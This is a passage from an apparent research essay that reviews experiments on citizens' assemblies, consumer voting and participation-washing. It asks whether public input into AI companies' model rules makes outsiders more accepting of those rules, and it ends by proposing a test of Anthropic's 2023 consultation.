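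Their other experiment found no gain. It used only five articles, on subjects such as abortion and taxation, and 1,150 people completed both surveys. Some of them voted on how each article should change. Those who then saw all five changed as they wanted were no more supportive than the control group, nor were people who read the account of a fair process. Hirschl and Hudson think fairness is hard to convey when people are concentrating on a few specific choices. A user who cares about one rule, such as whether ChatGPT may write erotica, is in much the same position.

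Everyone in these experiments also read that an elected assembly was writing the constitution and that voters would have to approve it in a binding referendum. An AI company's rules have neither safeguard, so reading about the company's careful process might reassure people less.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of ordinary people hears from experts, discusses a question and recommends a policy. The government usually doesn't have to follow the advice, and it often doesn't. France rejected 53% of the recommendations of its recent climate assembly and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

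Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested how outsiders react when a government follows or ignores a citizens' assembly. They showed 3,102 people in Belgium fictional news stories about how the Flemish government would spend €10 million on transportation. In some versions, an assembly of 50 citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without an assembly.

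Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran a similar experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. They described a plan to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most welfare benefits, asked each person for an opinion, and then told every respondent that the final decision had gone against their opinion.

The two studies used different scales, so the table gives each effect on acceptance as a share of the full scale.

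| Country | What respondents read | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Government adopted all of the assembly's advice | +7.5% |
| Belgium | Government adopted none of it | −8.8% |
| Ireland | Final decision followed the assembly's advice | +5.8% |
| Ireland | Final decision went against it | +1.4% (not significant) |
| Ireland | Voters decided in a referendum instead of parliament | +11.5% |

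In Belgium, people rated the government and its decision lower when it ignored an assembly than when it never held one. Adopting half of the assembly's advice also seemed to lower these ratings, by 0.15 to 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

This matters because partial adoption is common. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 assemblies, in which governments carried out all of the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. If the Belgian effects applied to that mix, and partial adoption lowered acceptance by an amount in the range above, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and the average effect of holding an assembly would be between −0.03 and +0.05 points.

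The Irish experiment found no such backlash, perhaps because of its design. The final decision went against every respondent's preference, so an assembly whose advice was overturned must have agreed with the respondent. Some respondents may have found that agreement comforting, which would have offset their annoyance at seeing the assembly ignored.

The same design makes it hard to tell why a respondent was more accepting when the decision followed the assembly's advice. In that case, the assembly had recommended against what she wanted. Learning that a group of ordinary people had studied the question and disagreed with her might have made her doubt her own opinion of the plan. Her greater acceptance would then reflect the assembly's conclusion rather than the fairness of holding an assembly.

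The assemblies in Ireland mainly affected people with little trust in politicians, much as the citizen forum in South Korea had the most effect on people who distrusted elites. That might encourage an AI company whose users distrust it, but those users have much less reason than Irish people did to believe that a panel's recommendations will be followed. Irish people had already seen assemblies lead to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion, and about two thirds of voters had heard of the assembly that met from 2016 to 2018.

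The referendum also had a larger effect than direct votes did in most of the Swedish experiments, where they raised acceptance by an average of about 6% of the scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not give their users a binding vote on how their models behave.

### What a vote seems to promise

Experiments on ordinary companies are closer to the AI case in one respect, because customers did not elect the people who make the decisions. In *Procedural Justice and the Risks of Consumer Voting*, Kim, John and colleagues (2019) report eight studies of what happens when a firm lets its customers vote. They argue that an invitation to vote makes people infer promises the firm never made.

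In a pilot study, 150 people read about an ice cream shop choosing its flavor of the year. Those who read that customers would vote were more likely to think the shop had promised three things:

- *Representation*: customers' opinions would count for more than the managers' opinions.
- *Consistency*: customers would get a say again in the future.
- *Nonsuppression*: the shop would not override the customers' favorite.

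People inferred the same promises when the shop only asked for feedback, although the first and last were weaker. In the next study, people were as upset when the shop broke an unspoken promise about representation as when it broke an explicit one.

Kim and colleagues then compared firms that kept each promise, firms that broke it and firms that never offered a vote. The first row below uses a ten-point scale, and the others use seven-point scales.

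| Promise | How the firm broke it | No vote | Promise kept | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fans' votes counted for only 10% in choosing the Super Bowl's best player | 5.47 | 6.49 | 4.03 |
| Consistency | A food company took away customers' vote on later decisions | 5.42 | 5.83 | 4.03 |
| Nonsuppression | A research council overrode the public's choice of a ship's name | 4.38 | 4.80 | 3.26 |

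In all three cases, people thought worse of an organization that broke the promise than of one that had never let anyone vote. Overriding the vote also lowered opinions more than honoring it raised them. For the ship, honoring the vote raised satisfaction with the council by 0.42 points, while overriding it lowered satisfaction by 1.12 points.

The ship experiment is the most relevant to outsiders. In 2016 Britain's Natural Environment Research Council asked the public to name a polar research ship. Boaty McBoatface won, but the council chose Sir David Attenborough. The 455 people in the experiment read different accounts of the vote, and the researchers excluded anyone who showed they knew about the real one. The ship was named Sir David Attenborough in every version, so differences in the outcome can't explain why people disliked the council more and liked the name less when the council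 had ignored the vote.

People did forgive an override when the winning name was Vladimir Putin. They were more satisfied with the council when it rejected that name than when it accepted it, although they still considered the rejection less fair. Users might likewise forgive OpenAI for refusing to allow individually tailored political messages, if they agree that these are dangerous.

Having a vote also made losing easier to accept when the organizers kept their promises. Kim and colleagues let people vote on the name of a research fund, and those whose choice lost rated their satisfaction with the organizers at 6.97 out of 10. People who disliked the name but had no vote rated it at 5.55. This fair process effect appeared among people who had voted, so it doesn't show that outsiders would react the same way.

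These studies measured satisfaction, and most of the decisions were trivial, such as choosing an ice cream flavor, which affects people less than a chatbot's refusal to answer them. Most AI companies' exercises also ask for opinions rather than votes, which should create weaker expectations about the outcome. Anthropic's exercise did use votes, and it invited people to help pick rules for its chatbot. Participants could reasonably have expected the winning rules to govern Claude, but Anthropic used the full set only in an experimental model.

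Facebook (now Meta) once let users vote on some company decisions. When it ended this policy in 2012, one user wrote, "You care about user democracy? Hardly". Such complaints come from users who cared enough to write, so they don't show what most people thought. Still, the company might have avoided the complaints by never offering the vote.

### Seeing the people behind a decision

Besides telling outsiders that it had consulted people, a company could let them hear from the participants, as the American experiment by Fulay and colleagues did by displaying recorded experiences. People in that experiment who had not given an interview were partly outsiders, since they could vote but had no chance to explain themselves.

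The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. The two groups may not be fully comparable. The display seems to have raised trust without persuading people, since it did not noticeably change which policies they supported.

When questioned afterwards, some people who had seen neither interviews nor a display doubted that the other voters were real. One said, "AI's gotten so smart, you don't know." An AI company that publishes a summary of what the public wants could face the same suspicion, and recordings or named participants might reduce it. Others wanted reasons, and one complained that majority support was no explanation because it didn't show whether a policy would be good for business.

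The experiment didn't involve a company's rules. Participants also spent time on the display, exploring about four profiles and listening to about six minutes of recordings on average. Few users are likely to do that before asking a chatbot for a recipe, so the people most open to this kind of evidence may never see it.

### Participation-washing

If the appearance of a fair process impresses outsiders, a company can gain from consulting people without letting them change anything. Critics call this *participation-washing*. Mona Sloane and colleagues use the term in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* and warn that developers can exploit the communities they involve. Abeba Birhane and colleagues also warn, in *Power to the People?*, that companies can co-opt participation.

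There are grounds for the concern about participation-washing. The commercial AI labs that Groves and colleagues studied gave participants no power to make decisions. In the constitution experiment, an account of careful listening seemed to raise support for a text that no comment had changed, which comes close to showing how participation-washing could work. Kim and colleagues point out that firms can use a vote to soften the reaction to unpopular decisions, though only if customers really decide the outcome. MacCoun had the same worry about settlement conferences, but there the person whose consent was sought had at least told her own story.

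A company may also risk less by ignoring advice than a government does. The Belgian respondents turned against the government because they read that it had rejected the assembly's recommendations. Newspapers cover such rejections, and assembly members can complain to reporters. Participants in a company's survey usually don't know each other or agree on a list of demands, so outsiders have little to compare with the final rules. OpenAI was an exception because it explained why it declined some proposals, which made it easier to criticize.

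Defenders can reply that even limited input improves the rules. The participants in OpenAI's survey wanted its models to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the model trained on Anthropic's public constitution showed less social bias than the standard one. Consulting no one until the public has a veto would mean giving up such improvements, so there is good reason to consult people even when they have no power to decide.

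Consulting people doesn't justify every claim a company might make afterward. A company that asked 1,000 people and changed two rules can truthfully say so, but not that the public wrote its rules. The charge of participation-washing is fair when a company presents the public's small influence as a large one. It is harder to establish whether the company meant to mislead, and its intent matters less to a user who has accepted a rule because she thinks people like her chose it.

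### Telling users about a real exercise

None of these experiments told people about a public consultation that an AI company had actually held, then measured whether they accepted the company's rules. A company could test this by asking users which of its rules they dislike, then randomly dividing the users into three groups. The first group would read only the disliked rule. The second would also read that about 1,000 members of the public had helped write principles for the company's AI. The third would read everything the second group read, plus exactly what the company had done with the results.

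For Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the full account would explain that the company added only one of the public's principles to Claude's constitution. If users became more accepting after reading the short account but not the full one, their acceptance would depend on not being told this. If the full account raised acceptance as much, the company would have a good answer to the charge of participation-washing.

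Such a test would need relatively few people. If the short account had as large an effect as following an assembly's advice did in Ireland, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 310 people in each group. The three groups would total about 930 people, fewer than Anthropic recruited for the exercise itself, though comparing the two accounts with each other might require more.
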